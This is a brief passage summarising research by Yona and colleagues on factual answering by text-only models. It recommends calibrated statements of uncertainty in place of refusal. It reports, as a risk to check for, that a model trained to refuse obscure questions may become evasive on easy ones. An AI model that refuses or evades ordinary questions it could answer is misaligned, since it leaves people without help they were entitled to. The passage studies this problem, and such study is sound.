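Yona and colleagues also recommend checking for side effects on other tasks, since a model trained to refuse obscure questions may become evasive on easy ones. They suggest that models express uncertainty instead of refusing. A model could answer that there is probably no handrail, and the person asking could decide how much risk to take. This only helps if the stated doubt matches the model's uncertainty about that particular answer, because a model that hedges every answer gives no guidance.

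Their argument is mainly about text-only models answering factual questions without search tools. They suspect that models in this setting may never separate truths from errors perfectly. They expect more room for basic improvement in tasks that involve images.
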